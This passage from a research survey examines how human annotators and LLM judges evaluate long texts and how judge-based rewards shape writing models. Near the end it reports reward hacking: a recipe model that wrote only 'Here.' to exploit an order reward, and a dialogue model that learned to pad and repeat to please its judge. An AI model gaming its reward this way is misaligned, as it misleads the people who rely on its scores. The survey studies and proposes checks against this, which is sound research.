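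Refusing to answer lowered the overall ratings most, and factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered them much less. To test the effect of tone, the researchers instructed models to write either cautiously or assertively, and themselves marked a sample of the errors. The table gives the percentage of responses with each error, excluding refusals.

| Style | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresents request, crowd | Misrepresents request, researchers |
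|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

In cautious responses, crowd workers reported more than half as many factual errors as the researchers did, but in assertive responses they reported less than a tenth as many. A reward model trained on labels like these could learn the bias against hedged answers that Fein and colleagues found. The study provides little evidence about self-contradiction, because the researchers found it in at most about 2% of responses.

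When annotators answer a separate question about contradictions, their answers may still reflect their overall opinion of the response. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd workers a response that a model had written for a different prompt. This makes the response irrelevant but cannot make it contradict itself. The workers still reported more self-contradictions in these responses, probably because they had already decided the responses were bad.

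### Judging a long text in parts

Having people judge only part of a text can save effort. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LongEval: Guidelines for Human Evaluation of Faithfulness in Long-form Summarization* (not the LongEval study by Wu and colleagues). They first surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 73% included no human evaluation of the long summaries. Only 12 of the 44 papers with human evaluation reported how much the annotators agreed.

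For their own experiment, they took 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles, averaging just over 200 words. Three annotators gave each summary a single rating for faithfulness to its source, and three judged it clause by clause. A summary's clause-by-clause score was the share of its clauses that the source supported. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators averaged 14.0 for the single ratings and 7.8 for the clause-by-clause scores. Judging a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as judging all of them (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89), although the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30 to 40%.

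Sampling works here because the score is an average, which can be estimated from half the clauses. A contradiction involves two clauses, and an annotator who judges 10 clauses out of 20 has a 24% chance of judging both. A bad order or a missing conclusion might not be visible in any sample. Krishna and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to coherence or to the choice of what to include.

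*CQA-Eval* (2025) supports that warning. Experts judged multi-paragraph answers to clinical questions, either as a whole or in parts. Judging in parts raised agreement on correctness from 0.74 to about 0.9 but lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to about 0.3. Experts can usually tell whether a sentence is correct without reading its neighbors, but to judge its relevance they need to see how it fits into the rest of the answer.

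### Crowd workers and experts on the same summaries

Haldar and colleagues probed judges' internal states using news summaries from SummEval, a 2021 benchmark in which five crowd workers and three experts rated every summary on the same four criteria. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely each group's ratings on one criterion matched its ratings on another. For the crowd workers, alpha ranged from 0.36 to 0.57 across the six pairs of criteria and averaged 0.45, so they came close to giving each summary the same grade on all four. The experts' average was 0.05. Their alpha was 0.52 for coherence and relevance and 0.43 for consistency and fluency, but slightly negative for the other four pairs.

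Alpha somewhat exaggerates the contrast because it also depends on how high the ratings are overall. The experts gave most summaries full marks for fluency but not for coherence, which lowers alpha between those criteria even if the same summaries did best on both. The crowd's most common rating was 4 on every criterion.

The next table shows how well the crowd's median rating and two LLM judges from 2025 and 2026 agree with the experts' median. The last column gives each expert's average agreement with the median of the other two.

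| Criterion | Crowd | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3.5 27B | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The crowd's coherence ratings were almost useless as a substitute for the experts', while both models did nearly as well as a single expert. Yet the crowd workers agreed with one another more than the experts did in a first round of rating, with an alpha of 0.49 compared with 0.41. The experts reached 0.71 only after a second round to correct their ratings. High agreement among annotators therefore doesn't show that they are measuring the quality named in the instructions.

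Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, used the same data to test how well crowd workers and GPT-4 find poor summaries, defined as those the experts rated 1, 2 or 3. The summaries are only a few sentences long, although the paper describes its subject as long-form text. The experts rated 41% of them poor on coherence, or about 654 of the 1,600. Crowd workers caught 22% of the poor summaries, and 46% of the summaries they flagged were poor, compared with 41% expected from flagging at random. GPT-4 caught 48% of the poor summaries, and 79% of the summaries it flagged were poor.

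GPT-4 and the crowd workers both missed most of the incoherent summaries, though GPT-4 did much better. Some of its mistakes came from mixing up the criteria, such as marking down a summary's coherence for its capitalization. Li and colleagues suggest that judging overall quality may work better than judging fixed aspects, whereas Xu and colleagues recommend replacing the overall score with separate ones. Of the two, only separate scores can measure structure, because an overall rating doesn't show how much structure contributed to it.

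### Experts on research reports

Newer label sets cover full research reports, but experts often disagree about these too. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428 overall, 0.503 for law and regulation, and 0.348 for the arts.

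The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for a model trained on these labels, but the real limit could be higher. If each expert independently picks the better report 83% of the time, two experts will agree on about 72% of pairs, but the majority of three will be right on 92%, so a perfect judge would match the majority on 92%. The paper's own model, at 65.7%, may have more room for improvement than the 71.4% limit suggests.

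In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), annotators from a pool of five experts read three reports individually before awarding gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Agreement was 55.0%. *CompareDR* (2026) has one reviewer compare 80 pairs of reports overall and on five dimensions. With only one reviewer, we can't tell how much of a judge's disagreement with the labels reflects the reviewer's taste.

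### Labels made by other models

Because careful human labels cost so much, some benchmarks use a model's judgments instead. Huang and colleagues labelled four of the five subsets of Long-form RewardBench this way:

1. GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each instruction, with weights that added up to 10.
2. GPT-4o scored every response on those criteria, and the weighted scores gave a total.
3. A program picked one response at random as the preferred one, along with three that had lower totals.
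4. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the preferred response with each of the others. The item survived only if the preferred response was clearly better every time.

If both models miss a contradiction, the label can favor the contradictory response, and a judge that notices the contradiction will then lose a point. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish a judge that misses the same errors as the labellers from one that assesses the text well. The mathematics subset avoids this problem because a program checks the answers.

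Gemini's check removes GPT-4o's individual mistakes but can make a shared bias worse. Suppose the better-organized response is less polished in each of 100 pairs, and each model independently prefers the polished one 60% of the time. Both models will choose the polished response in 36 pairs and the organized one in 16, and the check will discard the other 48, where they disagree. The share of labels that favor polish rises from 60% to 36/52, or 69%.

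GPT-4o often disagreed with its own labels when it had to pick the best of the four responses directly, so circular labels do not guarantee a high score for the model that made them. Its choices evidently depended on whether it scored responses against tailored criteria or compared them all at once. The preferred responses came mostly from large commercial models and the rejected ones mostly from smaller models, so a judge might do well by recognizing a strong model's writing.

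### What people can find when they look

People can still perceive structure when that is their task. Readers in the k-block shuffle test reliably noticed reordered articles, BooookScore's annotators found many gaps in book summaries, and NoCha's readers rarely mislabelled a claim about a whole novel.

Krishna and colleagues also planted errors in 50 summaries of stories about 5,000 words long and left another 50 intact. They adjusted the rest of each damaged summary to fit the error, so annotators had to check it against the story. The annotators were right 93% of the time without highlighted passages. In a later questionnaire, nearly all the annotators surveyed said they had to read the entire source. One had tried skimming but found it easier to read everything first.

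Instructions can also change annotators' overall scores. Hosking and colleagues found that when people checked for a list of errors before giving an overall score, their scores correlated more strongly with almost every error on the list. Asking annotators whether a report's conclusion follows from its evidence might therefore make their overall preferences depend more on the argument. But the labels would then reflect what the researcher asked about as well as what readers would have cared about on their own.

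### What a useful set of labels would need

A set of labels could test global judgment if it had these properties:

- Complete reading: annotators have enough time, and a few questions about distant parts of the text confirm that they read it.
- Separate ratings for order, support for conclusions, internal consistency and fit to the question. Goodreads stars combine all of these with taste.
- Texts with known faults, along with harmlessly edited controls. Each annotator should see only one version, because comparing two versions side by side reveals the edit.
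- Cases where structure and polish conflict, so that a judge can't succeed by rewarding good sentences.
- Several qualified readers per text, with their individual ratings published.
- Labels that do not depend on a model's opinion. A model can plant the faults, but people should confirm that they are real.

Such a set need not be very expensive. It could contain 100 reports of 3,000 words, each in a sound, a damaged and a harmlessly edited version, with three readers for every version. At the median pace of the story annotators, the 900 readings would take about 260 hours and cost about $5,200 at $20 an hour, the top rate that Krishna and colleagues paid. Specialists in medicine or law would charge more, and checking whether a report answers a technical question would take longer than reading it.

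## Methods designed to make judges check structure

Better labels would show which judges ignore structure, but developers would still have to fix those judges. The easiest remedies change the judge's prompt. Others have the judge work from a map of the text, or change the training of the judge or of the model that writes the text. Most experiments with these methods report better overall scores, but very few measured structure separately.

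### Rubrics and references

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* tested eight judges, dating from 2024 to 2026, with a plain prompt, a rubric, reference material, or both a rubric and reference material. The table gives their mean accuracy on texts averaging 9,250 tokens. The overall means for plain prompts, reference material and the combination are published, and the other means are calculated from the published scores.

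| Task | Plain | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 54.8 | 70.8 | 62.7 | 70.3 |
| RealDeepResearch | 41.8 | 47.9 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Surveys, structure | 54.5 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| Surveys, content | 58.1 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 53.4 |
| Medical reviews | 51.6 | 47.6 | 50.3 | 49.8 |
| Creative writing | 57.7 | 57.8 | – | – |
| VerifyBench | 54.9 | 54.7 | 81.7 | 78.4 |
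| **Overall** | 53.3 | 55.7 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| **Without the last two tasks** | 52.2 | 55.5 | 54.1 | 53.7 |

References appear to help judges most overall, but most of their advantage comes from VerifyBench, where the reference is the correct answer. Excluding VerifyBench and creative writing (which has no references), rubrics help most, and the gains are small.

Rubrics lowered all eight judges' accuracy on survey content and on medical reviews. Because the judges read the same texts, this is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be. Accuracy on the medical reviews was close to chance anyway, so the 9-point fall on survey content is stronger evidence. Accuracy may have fallen because the rubric directed the judges to qualities that mattered less to the experts.

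A rubric made seven of the eight judges more accurate at assessing survey structure. About half of the average gain came from GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose by 30 points, and some of the improvement may reflect fewer ties. A reference helped almost as much, but judges given both a rubric and a reference were less accurate than with a plain prompt. Prompts with both are the longest, so a developer should check for failed runs before concluding that the extra guidance confused the judge.

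Another precaution is to split coherence into parts and average two judges' scores. In *Agenda-based Narrative Extraction* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.1 rated sequences of news articles for logical flow, thematic consistency, chronological order and completeness. The judges' scores correlated at 0.53 for coherence and 0.88 for how well a sequence supported a given argument. Even when judges agree, they may share a mistake. *An Information-Geometric Justification for Composite Coherence in Event-Based Narrative Extraction* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, cautions that agreement between two strong judges doesn't show that they agree with human readers.

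### What a judge needs to see

A reference can make a judge worse when a task has many good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) changed only the material the judge received. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for errors in 310 short news summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty sentences the judge flagged and the share of sound sentences it left alone. Random guessing would score 50%.

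| Material shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy (%) | Sound sentences wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 80 |
| A good reference summary | 55.2 | 85 |
| The source article | 76.9 | 31 |
| The article and the reference | 61.8 | 70 |

Two good summaries can select different facts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compared the summary with the reference and flagged whatever the reference left out, even when the article supported it. On questions with a single correct answer, balanced accuracy was higher with the reference answer (91.9%) than with the source material (85.2%). The results for VerifyBench fit this pattern. A report can also have many good structures, so a single reference report might be a poor standard for judging organization, although references did help in judging the structure of surveys.

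A stronger judge did not make up for a missing source document. On 1,100 claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 all had a balanced accuracy of 56–59% without the document and 77–80% with it.

On 166 answers written from retrieved passages, Gemini, as the judge, found 92.7% of the marked errors when it saw the whole source and 90.8% when it saw only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text. It also raised slightly more false alarms with the shorter text. The same approach might catch the contradiction in the hospital's scanner report, because a search for sentences like "the scanner runs at 94% of capacity" should find the 62% on page two. It would not work for checking whether the report covers the alternatives to buying a scanner, because the search starts from a sentence in the report, and an omitted alternative has none.

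Some plausible changes to the procedure made judges perform worse. When Kumar and colleagues had the judge restate the source before judging summaries, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.5%, although the restatements were mostly faithful. In another test, they asked a judge that could not see the source to also check the answer for internal contradictions. The share of errors it found fell from 65% to 30%, because the errors conflicted with the source and not with the rest of the answer. Consistency with a source and internal consistency therefore need separate checks. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint worked better, cutting false alarms by 14% while lowering the share of errors found by only half a point.

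These experiments test whether statements match a source, not whether a long text is coherent. Supplying the source barely helped Gemini judge the summaries when the source was a long document.

### Maps of the text

If a judge can't keep track of a long text, it may do better with a shorter representation of the relevant relationships. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives*, built such a representation from the characters in a story. Their metric, NarrativeFactScore, uses GPT-4o-mini for every judgment:

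1. Go through the story scene by scene, collect the characters' names, and merge variants such as "Frodo" and "Frodo Baggins".
2. Extract relationships from each scene as triples, such as (Frodo, fears, Sauron). Repeat the extraction several times and keep the relationships that come up often.
3. Split the summary into atomic facts.
4. For each fact, retrieve the most similar scene and the three most relevant triples.
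5. Ask whether the fact is correct given this evidence and, if it isn't, how to correct it.

NarrativeFactScore is the share of a summary's facts that pass. In an example from *The Lord of the Rings*, one summary includes the claim that Sauron is pursuing Gandalf. An ordinary LLM judge accepted every fact in the summary, while NarrativeFactScore rejected the Sauron claim and gave the summary 75%.

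Jeong and colleagues compared the metric with human factuality scores for the book summaries in FABLES and for summaries in StorySumm, whose stories average 782 tokens. The table shows Kendall's tau.

| Method | FABLES | StorySumm |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| NarrativeFactScore without the graph | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| With a graph extracted in a single step | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| With the full graph | 0.33 | 0.31 |

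A graph made in a single step was slightly worse than no graph at all, so an inaccurate graph can mislead a judge. The full graph helped, but it favors relationships that recur. A betrayal that happens once may be missing from the graph, although the judge can still catch an error about it if the search retrieves the right scene. The graph can record that Frodo fears Sauron early on and resists him later, but the final score, like FActScore, ignores the order in which the summary presents the facts.

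Jeong and colleagues also used the metric's feedback to revise summaries of film scripts. Three rounds of revision raised the average NarrativeFactScore from 80.6 to 94.6. Because the same metric was used for both feedback and scoring, the gain partly reflects summaries being fitted to the metric. Word overlap with reference summaries rose by only about 2 points, though it is a weak test of factual accuracy.

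Another representation, the claim map, links each claim in a text to its evidence. Kumar and colleagues built one with a small model that only checks whether one statement follows from another. On 390 answers with sources, the map found 92.7% of the errors, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a quarter fewer false alarms. The map failed on summaries that paraphrased their source, flagging 96% of the bad ones and 92% of the good ones. When the researchers gave the map to Gemini as text, Gemini found more errors but raised 5.5 times as many false alarms as it did with the full source.

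The next table applies four kinds of map to the faults a long text can have.

| Map | What it keeps | A fault it can expose | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character graph | Lasting relationships | An ally described as an enemy | A missing subplot |
| Outline | The main point of each section | A conclusion placed before its evidence | Conflicting figures that the outline omits |
| Event timeline, as in DoveScore | Events and their order | True events in a false order | A recommendation with too little evidence |
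| Claim map | Links between claims and evidence | An unsupported conclusion | A confusing order of sections |

An outline of the scanner report might reduce page two to "current use of the scanner" and page eight to "the case for a second machine." The report would then look well organized, and the judge would not see that the figures on those pages contradict each other. A claim map would keep both figures but might not show that the report makes its recommendation before explaining the scanner's workload.

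### Training reward models on long inputs

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models to handle up to 128,000 tokens, but most of that length is source material in the prompt. The judge must decide which response fits the material best, and the responses need not be long.

Before training, even strong judges had trouble with this task. Skywork-Critic 70B, a generative reward model from 2024, was nearly always right when answers depended on a single document of under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, all four models tested scored below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two answers.

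LongRM trains the judge in two stages. In the first, a strong model finds the passages that matter and judges the responses from those passages alone. LongRM then adds the irrelevant passages back, so the judge learns to reach the same verdict from the long version. In the second stage, the judge learns to prefer verdicts that agree with their explanations. The training raised Qwen3 8B's benchmark score from 31.3% to 43.9%, compared with 40.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

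Random choice would score 37.5%, and Qwen3 started below that, so the gain is less impressive than it looks. Tang and colleagues found that judges often failed to answer in the required format when inputs were long, so part of the gain may come from learning to give a valid answer. The benchmark also takes its preferences from automatic measures, such as overlap with a reference summary.

The training method suits its purpose, but it teaches the judge to ignore irrelevant text, which can be the main fault when the text being judged is itself long. In the chemistry report that Qwen3-Max overrated, only a few sentences addressed the user's real problem. A judge that considered only those sentences might still overrate the report.

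### Rewards for order and discourse structure

Researchers have also tried to build structure into the reward for a writing model. Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018), in *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, did this for cooking recipes. They trained a scoring network to represent a recipe and its reversed copy as differently as possible. The network ignored the order of words within a sentence, so it had to rely on the order of the sentences. The reward for a generated recipe was

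similarity to the real recipe − similarity to the real recipe reversed

If these similarities are 0.7 and 0.2, the reward is 0.5. One version scored the whole recipe, and another scored each sentence together with its neighbours, in windows of three to six sentences. The table shows how closely the results matched real recipes in their sequences of four words, four actions and four changes to the ingredients.

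| Reward | Words | Actions | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.74 | 4.83 | 26.35 |
| Order of the whole recipe | 4.25 | 4.44 | 24.47 |
| Order within short windows | 4.88 | 5.60 | 29.14 |

Training with the whole-recipe reward worked worse than training without a reward, even though the reward measured a global property. Every word received the same credit, so the training signal didn't distinguish the sentences that had raised the reward from the rest.

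People also compared the recipes, but the only window-reward model they rated was also rewarded for word overlap. They preferred its order of actions to that of the model without a reward by 45% to 38%. Against a model rewarded only for word overlap, it was about even, at 40% to 41%. The human ratings therefore support the combined reward but don't show that rewarding order improved on rewarding word overlap alone.

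Without a safeguard, the writer model exploited the order reward. Given the title "Chili Grits" and a list of ingredients, it produced a recipe that was just the word "Here." Bosselut and colleagues prevented this by mixing in ordinary training on real recipes. *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation* (2018) questioned whether the reward models of the time would work for other kinds of long text.

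Later work used richer descriptions of structure. Rhetorical Structure Theory, which *Disco-RAG* (2026) summarizes, divides a text into small units and joins them in a tree. The tree's links distinguish main points from supporting material and label relations such as cause, contrast and elaboration. *Neural RST-based Evaluation of Discourse Coherence* (2020) found that adding automatically generated trees made a program more accurate at sorting texts into three levels of coherence.

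Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Align to Structure*, turned such patterns into rewards. One reward model scores surface features that make a text readable, and the other detects patterns in the discourse tree that are typical of human writing. Models trained with these rewards outperformed standard and RLHF-trained models on essays and summaries of long documents.

A discourse tree describes how parts of a text relate, but it doesn't establish that the relations hold. On page eight, both versions of the scanner report give the machine's heavy use as the reason for buying another, but the evidence on page two supports the recommendation in only one version. The two versions could still have identical trees. A reward for discourse patterns might help with order and organization, but it would need a separate check for contradictions.

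### Reinforcement learning for long writing

Other training methods give the model a single score for overall quality. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write up to 14,000 tokens, with equally weighted rewards for writing quality, length and format. The quality reward came from a reward model trained on human preferences. The target for a 3,000-word essay was 2,700 to 3,300 words, so a 1,350-word essay would earn half the length reward. The format reward penalized repetition, because a model could otherwise reach the target length by writing nearly identical paragraphs.

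With GPT-4.1 as the judge, LongWriter-Zero had win rates between 62% and 98% against six leading models from 2024 and 2025. Three annotators compared it with two of the six and also preferred it, though they declared more ties. Another test used Qwen2.5 72B as the judge. The quality reward was built from the same model, so this test was not an independent check.

*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM judge, Qwen-Plus, to compare each new text with a reference. The model being trained received a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. After a win, the next reference for that task was stronger. In one comparison on a writing benchmark, this pairwise reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 83.7 to 87.0, while scoring each text separately raised it to 84.5. The pairwise reward evidently taught the model more because it made finer distinctions between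 drafts.

Other LLM judges measured most of the gains from Writing-RL, but people also compared outputs for 100 instructions and preferred the trained models. Qwen-Plus agreed with people 75% of the time. Neither these comparisons nor the human ratings of LongWriter-Zero assessed structure separately from other qualities.

The choice of evaluation can also change which model ranks higher. On WritingBench, Wu and colleagues reported 8.69 out of 10 for LongWriter-Zero and 8.16 for GPT-4o, while Lei and colleagues reported 82.9 out of 100 for LongWriter-Zero and 83.4 for GPT-4o. Differences in the judge or the test settings could account for the reversal.

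### What a writer learns from local rewards

Suppose a writing model produces four scanner reports. Two are polished and two are plain, and one of each kind contains the contradiction. A judge that uses only local cues gives both polished reports 9 and both plain ones 7. The training method used for LongWriter-Zero converts each reward to

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The polished reports get +1 and the plain ones −1, whether or not they contradict themselves, so training reinforces polish but not consistency.

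Consistency could even get worse. If the judge rewards specific details, the writer will learn to include more of them, and each new claim can conflict with any earlier one. Doubling the number of claims from 20 to 40 roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could contradict each other, from 190 to 780.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) provides direct evidence, from dialogue, that a model can learn to exploit its judge. When trained with Qwen2.5 3B as the judge, the model began to write excessively long replies, reaffirm details of the conversation unnecessarily, and repeat recent turns word for word. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these habits but led to new ones. The study did not test structure in long reports, but a model rewarded for surface features would be expected to write longer and more agreeable replies.

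Bad feedback can do damage even when no model is trained on it. Kumar and colleagues had two small models revise their answers to instructions with specific requirements, such as a word limit. When the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, couldn't see the instructions, its advice lowered the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%. Telling the models to revise without giving them advice raised it to 87%. The judge's advice led them to break 331 requirements they had already met, including 146 that the judge hadn't mentioned and that the models broke while changing something else. A writer could damage a report similarly by improving one paragraph until it no longer agreed with another.

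A second judge can help expose this kind of exploitation. The tricks that the dialogue model learned were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used to train it. If a writer's scores rise with the training judge but not with another judge, the writer has probably learned the training judge's preferences. But if both judges overlook contradictions, both scores could rise while the reports become less consistent.
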